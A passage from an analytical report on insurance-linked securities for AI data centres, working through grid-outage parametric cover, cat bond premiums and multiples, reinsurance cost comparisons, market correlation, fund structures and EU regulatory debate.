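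### Cover for linked grid failures

Power cuts are the outage risk most like the storm risk investors already know, since they have a location and often a physical cause. According to Artemis, Jeremy Goodman of Guy Carpenter said in March that, for grid failures that hit several campuses at once, the market was offering "parametric outage layers" and collateralised securities that pay quickly and predictably. Smaller operators could also join a mutual to get larger limits than they could arrange alone. Goodman did not name a deal, a limit or a trigger, so it is unclear how much of this cover exists.

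In a simple version, three campuses like the example share a substation, and investors put up $90 million. After three days without grid power, the vehicle pays each affected campus $1 million a day. If a fault on one campus's own line lasts 60 days, that campus receives $57 million and investors keep the rest. If the shared substation fails for 60 days, the three campuses are due a total of $171 million, but the $90 million runs out on day 33. The vehicle would need almost twice as much money to cover the substation failure, which is the one the campuses have most reason to fear.

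A trigger based on grid power could also pay a campus with its own gas turbines $1 million a day while its halls ran normally. Measuring power inside the halls would prevent this, but investors would then bear the risk that the owner had neglected the generators. Cumulus Re avoids the problem by measuring the service that customers receive, which is easier for a public cloud than for a private campus.

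A bond triggered by a grid failure, whatever the cause, could cover some of the losses that infrastructure exclusions leave out of cyber policies. Its investors would also bear the risk of a deliberate attack on the grid, for which there are no long records like those used to price storm risk in ordinary cat bonds. The cyber bonds sold so far give little indication of what investors would charge for that risk, because the policies those bonds protect mostly exclude it.

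## Does the price work for insurers and investors?

Laurent Rousseau estimates that a $1 billion data centre bond could yield at least two percentage points more than comparable government bonds. Since the collateral earns roughly what Treasury bills earn, this implies a premium of about 2%, or $20 million a year, which is low for this market. New cat bonds in the second quarter of 2026 paid an average premium of 6.63%, and only 7% of the money raised went into bonds paying 3% or less, according to Artemis. Investors would accept a 2% premium only if they thought a loss was very unlikely.

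### What a two-point premium implies about the risk

Dividing the premium by a typical multiple shows how large an expected loss the premium could support. Over the past ten years, parametric bonds have paid investors an average of 2.4 times the expected loss and indemnity bonds 3.2 times, according to Insurance Insider ILS. For parametric bonds on US disasters other than earthquakes, the average is 3.5. The last row of the table uses Artemis' average for all new bonds in the second quarter.

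| Type of bond | Multiple | Expected loss that 2% supports | Total loss once in | Premium if expected loss is 1% | Premium if expected loss is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 2.4 | 0.83% | 120 years | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Indemnity | 3.2 | 0.63% | 160 years | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Parametric, US perils except earthquake | 3.5 | 0.57% | 175 years | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| All new bonds, April to June 2026 | 2.29 | 0.87% | 115 years | 2.3% | 4.6% |

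The number of years is based on the bond losing either everything or nothing. With partial payouts, investors would lose money slightly more often and lose everything slightly less often.

Parametric bonds have a low average multiple partly because so many of them cover earthquakes. Cat bond funds already hold a lot of US hurricane risk, and some European funds must keep a certain proportion of diversifying investments, so funds compete for earthquake bonds and accept lower premiums. A parametric bond covering Californian data centres against earthquakes might therefore sell at a multiple near 2.4, while one covering hurricanes or tornadoes would probably cost the sponsor more.

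On any row, the covered layer has to start above the losses that investors would expect more often than about once a century. Ordinary insurers would have to cover everything below it. Few cat bonds cover losses this rare. Only 6% of second-quarter issuance had an expected loss below 1%, and *Cat bond market breadth expands* (Evans, 2026) reported in November that the expected losses of new bonds were concentrated between 1% and 3%.

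Rousseau's figure would be too low for a riskier layer. The Florida hurricane notes that Citizens sold in 2025 had an expected loss of 1.56%. At the second-quarter multiple, a data centre bond with the same expected loss would pay about 3.6%. If the expected loss were 2%, investors receiving a two-point premium would earn no more on average than they would from Treasury bills, and they could still lose their whole investment.

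Rousseau said "at least", so a higher premium would not contradict the estimate. Rousseau may also have meant the yield after expected losses. In that case, an indemnity bond at the ten-year average multiple would pay a premium of 2.9% and have an expected loss of 0.9%, equivalent to a total loss about once in 110 years.

### The price of very remote risks

Average multiples can make the safest layers look cheaper than they are. Investors want a minimum payment for risking their money, however small the modelled chance of a loss. The lowest premium in the second quarter was 1.95%, on a rated class of notes covering German floods. Another class, covering Florida storms, had an expected loss of only 0.13%. Its premium must have been at least 1.95%, or 15 times its expected loss.

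This minimum matters for a single campus far from the coast. At the $4 billion example campus, the $500 million indemnity bond had an expected loss from tornadoes of 0.06% to 0.20% a year. A two-point premium would cost the sponsor $10 million a year for an expected recovery of $300,000 to $1 million. Investors would earn 10 to 33 times the expected loss, and few sponsors would want to pay that much unless a lender required the cover.

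Pooling sites brings the price closer to the risk. Ten separate $500 million bonds at 2% would cost $100 million a year. The shared bond for ten campuses described earlier has an expected loss of about 1%, so even at a multiple of 3.5 it would cost $17.5 million a year, or $1.75 million per campus. However, the first claim could use up the shared bond.

The first data centre bond might also have to pay investors extra for its novelty. The early cyber bonds paid more than eight times their expected loss. At a multiple of eight, two points would support an expected loss of only 0.25%, equivalent to a total loss once in 400 years.

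### Why a sidecar can aim for 15%

Niklaus Hilti expects Euler's planned sidecar to return more than 15%, according to Insurance Journal. A bond that paid two percentage points on top of a 3.66% collateral return would yield 5.66% in a year without losses. The sidecar's investors would also share the insurer's smaller and more frequent losses, so its higher expected return does not necessarily make it a better investment.

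The next table compares a remote bond with the $1 billion sidecar in the earlier example. The comparison assumes yearly chances of 2% for the sidecar's $110 million tornado loss and 1% for its $700 million hurricane loss. All figures in the table are shares of the collateral.

| Yearly average | Remote bond | Example sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 2.00% | 15.00% |
| Commission to the insurer | None | −3.00% |
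| Routine claims | None | −3.00% |
| Disaster claims | −0.60% | −0.92% |
| Return on collateral | 3.66% | 3.66% |
| Expected return | 5.06% | 11.74% |

The sidecar receives far more premium because lower layers cost more to insure and many of its policies will never have a large claim. Its investors need that income because they would lose 57% of their money in the hurricane year.

The expected return in the example is still below 15%. The insurer could reach 15% by charging its customers about 27% more for the same cover, which would be difficult while property insurance prices are falling. Backing the same policies with $712 million of collateral instead of $1 billion would also bring the expected return to 15%, but investors would then lose 82% of their money in the hurricane. A sidecar's target return is therefore hard to judge without knowing how much collateral backs the policies.

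Past returns offer some support for Hilti's figure. EY's *Property and casualty sidecars* puts year-to-date returns for 2025 at about 15% for sidecars, compared with 8% for cat bonds and 16% for shares. Los Angeles had very costly wildfires that year, but no hurricane made landfall in the United States, according to Reinsurance News (2026). A portfolio of data centres could perform quite differently, because one campus may account for a large part of its value.

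### When reinsurance costs less than a bond

A sponsor that could buy the same protection from a reinsurer has little reason to pay more for a bond. Both prices start with the expected loss, but they differ in how much capital stands behind the cover and what its owners want to earn:

reinsurer's price = expected loss + capital held × extra return its shareholders want

bond's cost = expected loss + investors' margin + yearly share of set-up costs

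A $500 million layer with an expected loss of 0.6% a year loses an average of $3 million a year. A bond with a two-point premium costs $10 million a year. If modellers, lawyers and arrangers charge $3 million to set it up, spreading that over a three-year term raises the annual cost to $11 million. The table shows what a reinsurer would charge if its shareholders wanted a return six percentage points above that on safe assets. The six points and the set-up cost are both assumptions.

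| Capital the reinsurer holds | Reinsurer's yearly price | Compared with the bond |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $6 million | $5 million cheaper |
| $100 million | $9 million | $2 million cheaper |
| $133 million | $11 million | The same |
| $250 million | $18 million | $7 million dearer |
| $500 million | $33 million | $22 million dearer |

The reinsurer is cheaper than the bond if it needs less than about 27 cents of capital for each dollar of cover. Its running costs, which the table leaves out, would lower that threshold a little. A large, diversified reinsurer might need only 10 or 20 cents for one inland campus, but close to a dollar for a campus on the Texas coast if it already covered part of the losses at many others there. In that coastal case, the bond would cost a third as much as the reinsurance.

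A reinsurer near its cap for one address may have to hold much more capital against the next dollar of cover there, or refuse to sell it. This constraint is the best argument for a bond at a very large campus, even an inland one. But a small bond is expensive for its size. The same $3 million of set-up costs would add 2% a year to the price of a $50 million bond, doubling it.

Market evidence fits this pattern. Howden's *Re-balancing* (2025), a report on the January 2026 renewals, found that cat bonds could often be cheaper than traditional reinsurance. According to Asia Insurance Post, Howden's reinsurance business found at mid-year that prices were most favourable to buyers in the top layers, where competition from cat bonds was strongest. Most of those bonds cover the peak hurricane risks that require reinsurers to hold the most capital.

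Full collateral can also cost investors money after a disaster. The sponsor may keep their money until it knows how much it owes. Guy Carpenter lists this "trapped collateral" among the frictions between investors and the insurance industry, according to Artemis' *Alt capital sustainability hinges on modeling, transparency, careful product sequencing*. A data centre claim could take a long time to settle if it depended on when new switchgear arrived. If the sponsor kept $500 million for two extra years without paying a premium, investors would forgo $20 million, two thirds of what they had earned over the bond's normal term. They would probably ask for a higher premium or a limit on the delay.

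In return, the sponsor gets what AM Best (2025) calls "fully collateralized multi-year reinsurance". Most reinsurance contracts renew every year, so their price can change. The bond would cost $33 million over three years. Annual reinsurance starting at $11 million would cost $29.8 million over the same period if its price fell 10% each year, or $44 million if a disaster elsewhere raised its price by half after the first year.

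A bond protects its sponsor from such a rise only until it matures. In Insurance Business' *Alarm raised as private capital floods into insurance*, Stefan Golling of Munich Re, which competes with private investors, said that some of them left the market after Hurricane Ian in 2022, just as insurers wanted to renew their cover. This pushed prices up, he said. A sponsor whose bond matured at such a time would have the same difficulty replacing it.

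### Prices in 2026 and the January 2027 renewals

Reinsurance became much cheaper during 2026. Howden recorded a 14.7% fall in the price of property catastrophe reinsurance in January. It found a 17.5% fall for direct and facultative cover, which is closer to what a data centre needs because it includes reinsurance of individual large properties. Willard (2026) reported in *Global and US property cat rates down 16%* that Guy Carpenter's index of catastrophe reinsurance prices was down 16% by July, both globally and in the United States.

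Bond prices fell along with reinsurance prices, so cheaper reinsurance does not necessarily weaken the case for a bond. The average multiple on new cat bonds dropped from 3.14 in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.29 a year later, so sponsors paid 27% less for each dollar of expected loss. Investors' average margin above expected loss fell by about a quarter, to 3.74 percentage points. These figures somewhat exaggerate the fall because the newer bonds were riskier on average, and riskier bonds tend to have lower multiples, but Artemis found that multiples were lower at every level of expected loss. On this rough measure, bond prices fell at least as fast as reinsurance prices.

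Spreads continued to fall into the autumn. Evans (2026), in *Cat bond risk spreads fall 9.5% in September*, attributed part of that month's fall to the hurricane season, since the risk left in existing bonds declines as the season passes. Treasury yields rose at the same time, which offset some of the income investors lost. The sponsor pays only the premium, so it gets the full benefit of lower spreads. SCOR Investment Partners, a fund manager, expected lower spreads to attract more sponsors before the end of the year, according to Willard (2026), in *Lower spread environment may encourage more cat bond sponsors in Q4’26*.

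Early signals for 1 January 2027 point to further cuts in reinsurance prices:

- Insurers that Moody's surveyed thought a fall of 7.5% to 15% in 2027 most likely, according to Evans (2026), in *Property reinsurance prices most likely to fall 7.5% to 15% in 2027*.
- By 9 November reinsurers were facing cuts of 10% or more, according to Green (2026), in *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1*.
- Hannover Re also expected lower prices, but thought the cuts would slow, Reinsurance News reported.

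Reinsurers can afford to lower their prices. They earned a 19.9% return on equity in the first half of 2026, according to Insurance Business' *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026). In AM Best's *Record breaking Catastrophe Bond Issuance in First Half of 2026* (2026), a director of the rating agency estimated that the supply of capital exceeded demand by more than 25%. S&P Global Ratings expects downward pressure on prices to continue through 2027 but thinks reinsurers will still cover their cost of capital, according to its *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026). A large hurricane or earthquake could quickly change these forecasts.

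A 10% cut would reduce the $11 million price in the example to $9.9 million. To match that, a bond would need a premium of about 1.8%, which is below the lowest premium on any new bond in the second quarter. Bonds could still become cheaper. Evans (2026), in *Catastrophe bond soft market not yet at 2017 levels*, reported in September that the consultancy Lane Financial thought the period of low prices could last another year.

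Prices for ordinary catastrophe cover are only a rough guide to what the last billion dollars of cover at a large campus would cost. Reinsurers may cut their prices for Florida homes but still refuse to go above their caps at a data centre. The owner's alternative to the bond would then be to leave the amount above those caps uninsured, so the price cut would make little difference to the decision.

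### Whether everyone in the chain can profit

Artemis interprets Gianfranco Lot's condition about the economics to mean that the price has to work for brokers, insurers, reinsurers and investors. The data centre's owner, or a tenant whose lease requires it to pay for insurance, has to be willing to pay them all.

Two points would earn investors too little money. After an expected loss of 0.6%, a fund with $20 million in the bond would earn an average of $280,000 a year more than on Treasury bills. That would not cover the $500,000 model licence and specialist in the earlier example of Dinesh Pawar's objection. The fund could instead buy a bond it already knows how to model, at an average margin of 3.74 points, though it would take more risk. Although spreads have fallen, the investment adviser Sage Advisory thinks those bonds still pay one of the widest risk premiums available after expected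 losses (Willard, 2026, *Despite softening spreads, cat bond risk premium remains among widest available*).

The owner gains if the cover allows it to borrow more. The next table assumes that a lender will lend an extra $500 million if the owner buys $500 million of top-layer cover. The loan costs 7% a year and the owner wants 12% on its own money, so replacing $500 million of its money with debt saves $25 million a year. The insurer needs $1.5 million for its costs and profit, and the broker takes 10% of what the owner pays. The premiums of 3.5% and 7% are 3.5 times the expected losses of 1% and 2%.

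| $ million a year | 2% premium | 3.5% premium | 7% premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium to investors | 10.0 | 17.5 | 35.0 |
| Set-up costs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Insurer's costs and profit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Broker's commission | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Total the owner pays | 13.9 | 22.2 | 41.7 |
| Owner's saving from the larger loan | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Owner's gain or loss | +11.1 | +2.8 | −16.7 |

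At a 2% premium, everyone can make money. At 3.5%, the owner's gain is small, and a reinsurer between the insurer and the bond would want some of it. At 7%, the owner would do better to put in more of its own money. The table leaves out what the cover might pay the owner after a disaster, but in these examples that averages no more than $10 million a year, which is too little to make the 7% bond worthwhile.

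The insurer's payments to investors are fixed for three years, but the owner's policy probably renews every year, so the insurer could lose money if premiums fall. Marsh reported that property insurance prices fell 10% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling 12% in the second (Willard, 2026, *Global property insurance rates fall 10% in Q3'26*). If the owner's $13.9 million premium fell by 10% a year, the insurer's $1.5 million would shrink to $250,000 in the second year, and in the third it would lose almost $900,000. A three-year policy would solve this, but the owner would give up the chance of a cheaper renewal.

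The result depends most on how much more the lender will lend for each dollar of extra cover. If it lent only another 50 cents, the owner's saving would fall to $12.5 million, and even the bond with a 2% premium would cost more than it saved. A technology company that can borrow cheaply without the cover would save even less. The price is most likely to work for a developer that has one large campus where reinsurers have already reached their limits, and a lender that will not proceed without more insurance.

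## Would the risk be independent of financial markets?

Investors buy cat bonds largely because hurricanes and earthquakes do not depend on share prices. A pension fund that holds mostly shares and company debt can add cat bonds and expect them to keep paying interest in a market crash. A bond on an AI data centre might be less useful to the fund, because one event could reduce the value of both the bond and the technology shares the fund already owns. Investors who feared this would want a higher premium, and in the earlier example the data centre's owner gained little from the cover once the premium reached 3.5%.

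### Pawar's argument and the likely size of the effect

Some large data centre operators have borrowed heavily in the bond market. Dinesh Pawar of Twelve Securis said in Miami that if a big system outage took a data centre offline, the operator's debt would fall in price and the share market might fall too. A cat bond that covered the outage would lose money at the same time. The investment manager would then have to tell clients that a supposedly independent investment had fallen with everything else. According to Artemis, Pawar's clients wanted new risks because shares and bonds had been falling together.

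A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a bond has a 0.6% yearly chance of a total loss, and every such loss comes with a 10% fall in the share market, far more than the loss of one campus would probably cause. Share returns typically vary by about 16% a year. A correlation of 0 means that two investments show no tendency to move together, and 1 means that they move in lockstep. Here it is:

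correlation = √(chance of loss × chance of no loss) × market fall ÷ yearly variation in share returns

This comes to 0.077 × 10% ÷ 16%, or about 0.05. If the market fell only 1%, the correlation would be 0.005.

The extra premium would also be small. In the capital asset pricing model, a standard formula in finance, investors want a higher return on an asset that tends to fall with the share market. If they expect shares to earn five percentage points more than safe assets, the formula adds about 0.12 points to the bond's premium, or $600,000 a year on a $500 million bond.

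The formula probably understates what a fund manager would ask for. Clients may mind a loss in a crisis more than the same loss in a good year, and a manager who has promised returns independent of financial markets could lose clients over a single event. The calculation also shows that low past correlations are weak evidence of independence. A bond could lose everything in the same week as a 10% market fall and still have a correlation close to zero, because such weeks are rare.

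### How a disaster and a market fall could coincide

A disaster could itself move markets. The bonds under discussion in April would probably cover only natural disasters, so they would not cover an outage like the one in Pawar's example unless a storm or earthquake caused it. But if a hurricane hit several campuses in Texas, the bonds would lose money, and shares in the companies using those campuses could fall at the same time. A large technology company could absorb the damage, but a developer with only one campus might not be able to, and the price of its debt could drop sharply.

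However, the bond's payout would reduce that drop. In the earlier example, a lender with $20 billion at stake in a $25 billion campus was $1 billion short after a $12 billion loss, because the owner had only $6 billion of insurance. If the owner had also had $1 billion of cover from a cat bond, the bond's investors would have lost $1 billion and the lender nothing. Pawar's two losses would therefore partly offset each other for natural disasters, at least where the payout reaches the lender.

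A market fall could also change the chance or size of an insured loss. A developer that ran out of money might leave halls half built or cut maintenance. At the example campus, neglected roofs that let in rain could more than triple the investors' expected loss from tornadoes.

Falling chip prices would instead reduce claims under a policy that pays replacement cost. The $1.2 billion tornado claim included $800 million for chips. If new chips cost 25% less, the claim would drop to $1 billion and investors would lose nothing instead of $200 million. Claims for lost income could shrink too, since a hall without a tenant has no rent to lose. But an owner whose equipment was insured for more than it was worth would have less reason to prevent a fire. A natural disaster bond would exclude that fire, and if the bond were parametric, with a payout based on wind speed, maintenance and chip prices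 wouldn't affect it either.

Finally, even a bond limited to natural disasters could fall in price when AI shares do. If a fund's clients withdrew money to cover losses on those shares, its manager might have to sell cat bonds at a discount even though no disaster had occurred.

| How losses could coincide | Natural disasters, parametric | Natural disasters, indemnity | Outages also covered |
|---|---|---|---|
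| A disaster moves markets | Only if a storm or earthquake does | Only if a storm or earthquake does | Also after software or equipment failures |
| A market fall changes the insured loss | Avoided | Partly avoided | Not avoided |
| Investors sell everything at once | Not avoided | Not avoided | Not avoided |

Forced selling would hurt investors more than the sponsor. If a fund sold its share of a $500 million bond at 90 cents on the dollar, it would lose 10% of its investment, but the collateral account would still hold the full $500 million.

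### What happened in past market falls

There is no data centre bond to study, so the evidence comes from insurance-linked securities (ILS) that cover other risks. In an analysis published by the CFA Institute (2021), an association of investment professionals, an index of ILS funds had a correlation of 0.2 with large US companies' shares and 0.1 with US bonds from 2005 to 2021. A correlation of 0.2 means that movements in shares can account for about 4% of the variation in the funds' returns. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because some ILS funds hold private contracts that rarely trade, and managers' estimates of their value can be slow to reflect a market fall.

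The funds also provided useful diversification in the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid crash of 2020, according to the CFA Institute. But both episodes showed that trouble in financial markets could still affect the bonds. In 2008, some bonds were vulnerable because Lehman Brothers had guaranteed their collateral. Moving collateral into Treasury money-market funds later removed most of the risk that a bank failure would cause a bond to fail, but it did not prevent forced selling, which was the problem in 2020.

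The World Bank sold pandemic bonds in 2017, and Covid-19 triggered them in 2020, a few weeks after it had caused the crash in shares. This is the closest precedent for Pawar's worry, although a pandemic disrupts the whole economy and the loss of one campus would not.

In March 2026 the Iran war pushed down shares, bonds and even precious metals. Swiss Re's global cat bond index held steady, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Artemis reported that UCITS cat bond funds, which EU rules allow managers to sell to the general public, gained an average of 0.35% in the four weeks to 27 March.

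The fall in AI shares that autumn was a more relevant test because it hit the companies that build and use data centres. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026).

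Cat bond funds kept making money. Their average return for the year was 6.67% by 25 September (Evans, 2026, *UCITS cat bond funds average 6.67% return YTD*) and 8.37% by 27 November (Evans, 2026, *UCITS cat bond funds deliver 8.37% average 2026 return by Nov 27th*), so they gained about 1.6% in those nine weeks. A wider index, which also includes private insurance contracts, rose 1.07% in October (Willard, 2026, *ILS funds upward trajectory continues in 2026, average October return hits 1.07%*).

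The gain was smaller than in the same nine weeks of 2025, when monthly figures from Artemis imply a return of about 2.2%. Forced selling is an unlikely explanation. It would have pushed bond prices down and spreads up, but spreads fell in October to their lowest level since 2017. *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November* (Evans, 2026) reports that they fell again in November, apart from a slight rise in the last week, and suggests that this may be a return to the market's usual pattern after the hurricane season. Lower spreads also reduce investors' income, which probably explains most of the difference in returns.

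The autumn is good evidence that a large fall in AI shares need not lead investors to sell off cat bonds. It provides little evidence about the other two ways losses could coincide, because no dedicated data centre bond existed and no disaster destroyed a major campus in those weeks. The fund figures also end a week before a further fall in US shares on 4 December, which Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (December 2026).

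Catastrophe bonds can lose money even if their risk is independent of financial markets. Hurricane Ian cut the value of cat bond funds by 6.5% within about a month in 2022, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Pure-play cat bond funds stabilise after 6.5% losses on Hurricane Ian* (2022). Shares also fell that year for unrelated reasons, so investors who held both could have lost money on both.

### Who would bear a loss

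Most of the money at risk belongs to the clients of a few specialist managers. Fermat, the largest hedge fund manager focused on cat bonds, had about $11 billion in March, according to Insurance Journal. UCITS funds held nearly $21.8 billion by the end of September, about a third of the cat bond market (Evans, 2026, *UCITS catastrophe bond funds keep growing, near $21.8bn combined AUM after September*).

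This concentration limits how much a single bond could raise. Suppose every manager caps a data centre bond at 2% of its fund. A $1 billion bond would then need buyers with $50 billion of cat bonds between them, almost three quarters of the market. If two or three of the biggest managers declined to buy, the sponsor would have to offer a smaller bond or persuade the others to take more than 2%.

The same cap would keep each client's loss small. A pension fund with $200 million in such a fund would have $4 million in the data centre bond. If a tornado wiped out the bond and the pension fund's $5 billion of shares fell 1% on the news, the pension fund would lose $4 million on the bond and $50 million on the shares. Pawar's objection is therefore more about what managers have promised their clients than about the size of the loss. It would matter more in a fund that held only data centre risk.

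Investors' share of disaster losses may grow as reinsurers take less. Reinsurers covered just over 10% of insured catastrophe losses in 2024, half the historical average, according to S&P figures in a Bloomberg story republished by Carrier Management. In the same story, Brian Schneider of Fitch Ratings said reinsurers might become more like risk managers, passing risk to capital markets. He also worried about "naive capital" in sidecars, from investors who do not expect to pay for hailstorms, wildfires and floods. Such investors might be particularly surprised by losses from a data centre sidecar, which could also cover electrical fires and leaks.

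### Which kind of fund could hold the risk

Luca Albertini, chief executive of the fund manager Leadenhall Capital Partners, argued in September that the right fund structures must be in place before investors' money goes into data centres, cyber and AI (Willard, 2026, *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*). His argument reflects the way these risks can accumulate.

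One reason to match the fund to the risk is that a data centre claim could take years to settle, while clients of an ordinary cat bond fund can withdraw money regularly. Suppose a $1 billion fund has $50 million in the example bond when a tornado hits the campus. Investors might lose nothing or 40% of their principal, depending on how the insurer values the chips, so the fund's stake is worth between $30 million and $50 million. If the manager values it at $50 million and clients with half the fund's money leave at that price, the remaining clients will bear any loss alone. A $20 million loss would then cost them 4% of their money instead of 2%.

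If the bond later paid in full, valuing the stake at $30 million would merely reverse the unfairness. A separate fund that barred withdrawals until the bonds matured would share the loss equally. It would also keep data centre risk away from clients who were promised independence from the share market, which would answer much of Pawar's objection. However, it would attract fewer buyers, because clients would have to choose the new risk deliberately and give up access to their money.

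Albertini told Insurance Insider ILS that the market had suffered for five years from backing risks that nobody had modelled. He later told Artemis that clients expected discipline from managers and would quickly spot bad behaviour. A manager who bought a data centre bond would therefore need a convincing model before a disaster, because clients would be unlikely to accept one produced afterwards.

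### Whether the money would stay

A cat bond's collateral is safe until the bond matures, so a lender's main concern is whether the sponsor can replace the bond afterwards. The market for new issues closed for several months after Lehman failed, and sponsors could not have replaced a maturing bond at a reasonable price during that time.

Niklaus Hilti of Euler treats investors' ability to leave as a strength. Hilti told Bloomberg, in the story that Insurance Journal republished, that the oil rig vehicle returned between 18% and 24% over its two years. Hilti's approach is to return investors' money once insurers no longer need it. That does no harm if ordinary insurance has become plentiful, but it is a problem if investors leave during the shortage, for example because a tornado has just cost them half their money.

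There are signs that investors have become more patient. An executive at Howden's capital markets business claimed that most outside money in reinsurance is now there for the long term, not just to exploit high prices (Willard, 2026, *Large majority of alternative capital is now strategic, says HCMA’s Kusche*). Institutions that invest directly, rather than through independent fund managers, were the fastest-growing group in 2025, according to Marsh figures (Evans, 2026, *Direct institutional investor allocations to reinsurance grew at fastest rate in 2025*). They are less exposed to client withdrawals than fund managers are. But Howden and Marsh both arrange deals for this money, and 2025 was a profitable year, so a severe hurricane season would be a better test of investors' patience.

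Reinsurers question whether private investors will stay after large losses, for both competitive and prudential reasons. Stefan Golling of Munich Re said that hedge funds and other private investors could make the market more volatile, according to Insurance Business' *Hedge funds shake up reinsurance*. He cited investors who left after Hurricane Ian. They did leave, but reinsurers also raise prices and reduce cover after large losses, as they did after Hurricane Katrina.

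### What regulators have said

Regulators have raised two different concerns, about private equity firms that own insurers and about ordinary savers who hold cat bonds.

In February EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, opened a consultation on how to oversee insurers and reinsurers owned by private equity firms. The risks it listed included short investment horizons that may conflict with promises to policyholders. Petra Hielkema, its chair, said such owners could bring capital, expertise and competition but that "long term is not five years", according to Private Equity Wire. Carrier Management, covering the same story, reported that the Bank of England has warned that private equity's growing role in insurance increases the risk of fire sales.

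The trade body Insurance Europe replied to EIOPA that these risks "do not inevitably arise" with private equity. The firms' share of the European market is small, at 2.4%, but exceeds 15% in Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal, according to Claims Journal's *Insurers Acting Like Banks Must Grasp Loan Risk, EIOPA Says* (2026).

These warnings apply only indirectly to data centre bonds, because an insurer's owner can change how the insurer invests the money behind its policies, whereas a cat bond investor has no control over the collateral. The warnings are more relevant to an insurer that covers data centres and also lends to them. A disaster at one campus could leave it with both a claim and a bad loan, and a fall in AI shares could reduce the value of its other loans when it needed cash to pay the claim.

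In June 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) advised the European Commission that cat bonds might belong in funds not aimed at ordinary savers. It proposed capping them at 10% of a UCITS fund. According to Insurance Journal, ESMA policy officer Kian Navid told Bloomberg that cat bonds were harder to value and sell than shares or ordinary bonds, though the authority was not judging whether they were good investments. Bonds covering data centres could be even harder to value, because of the centres' chips and disputed claims.

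Fund managers oppose the cap. Daniel Grieger of Plenum Investments said that Plenum's clients were pension funds, hedge funds and family offices, which understand such assets (Insurance Journal, 2025). In November he argued that the cap would leave investors with more risk (Willard, 2026, *ESMA proposal to limit cat bonds in UCITS funds*). The European fund industry's trade association called cat bonds a "precious diversifier" and asked the EU to leave the rules alone (Evans, 2026, *EFAMA says cat bonds a "precious diversifier", UCITS eligibility should remain unchanged*). John Seo expects investors to find another way to hold the bonds if the EU adopts the cap. All of them earn fees from cat bonds or represent firms that do.

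If the specialist UCITS funds had to meet a 10% cap without changing their legal form, they might have to sell as much as $19.6 billion of cat bonds, more than sponsors issued in the first half of 2026. They would have to sell even if share prices had not fallen, and an untested data centre bond would become much harder to sell. Navid said regulators wanted to avoid making managers liquidate their funds, so a long transition is more likely. Managers could move clients into other kinds of fund during the transition, though some clients might withdraw their money instead.
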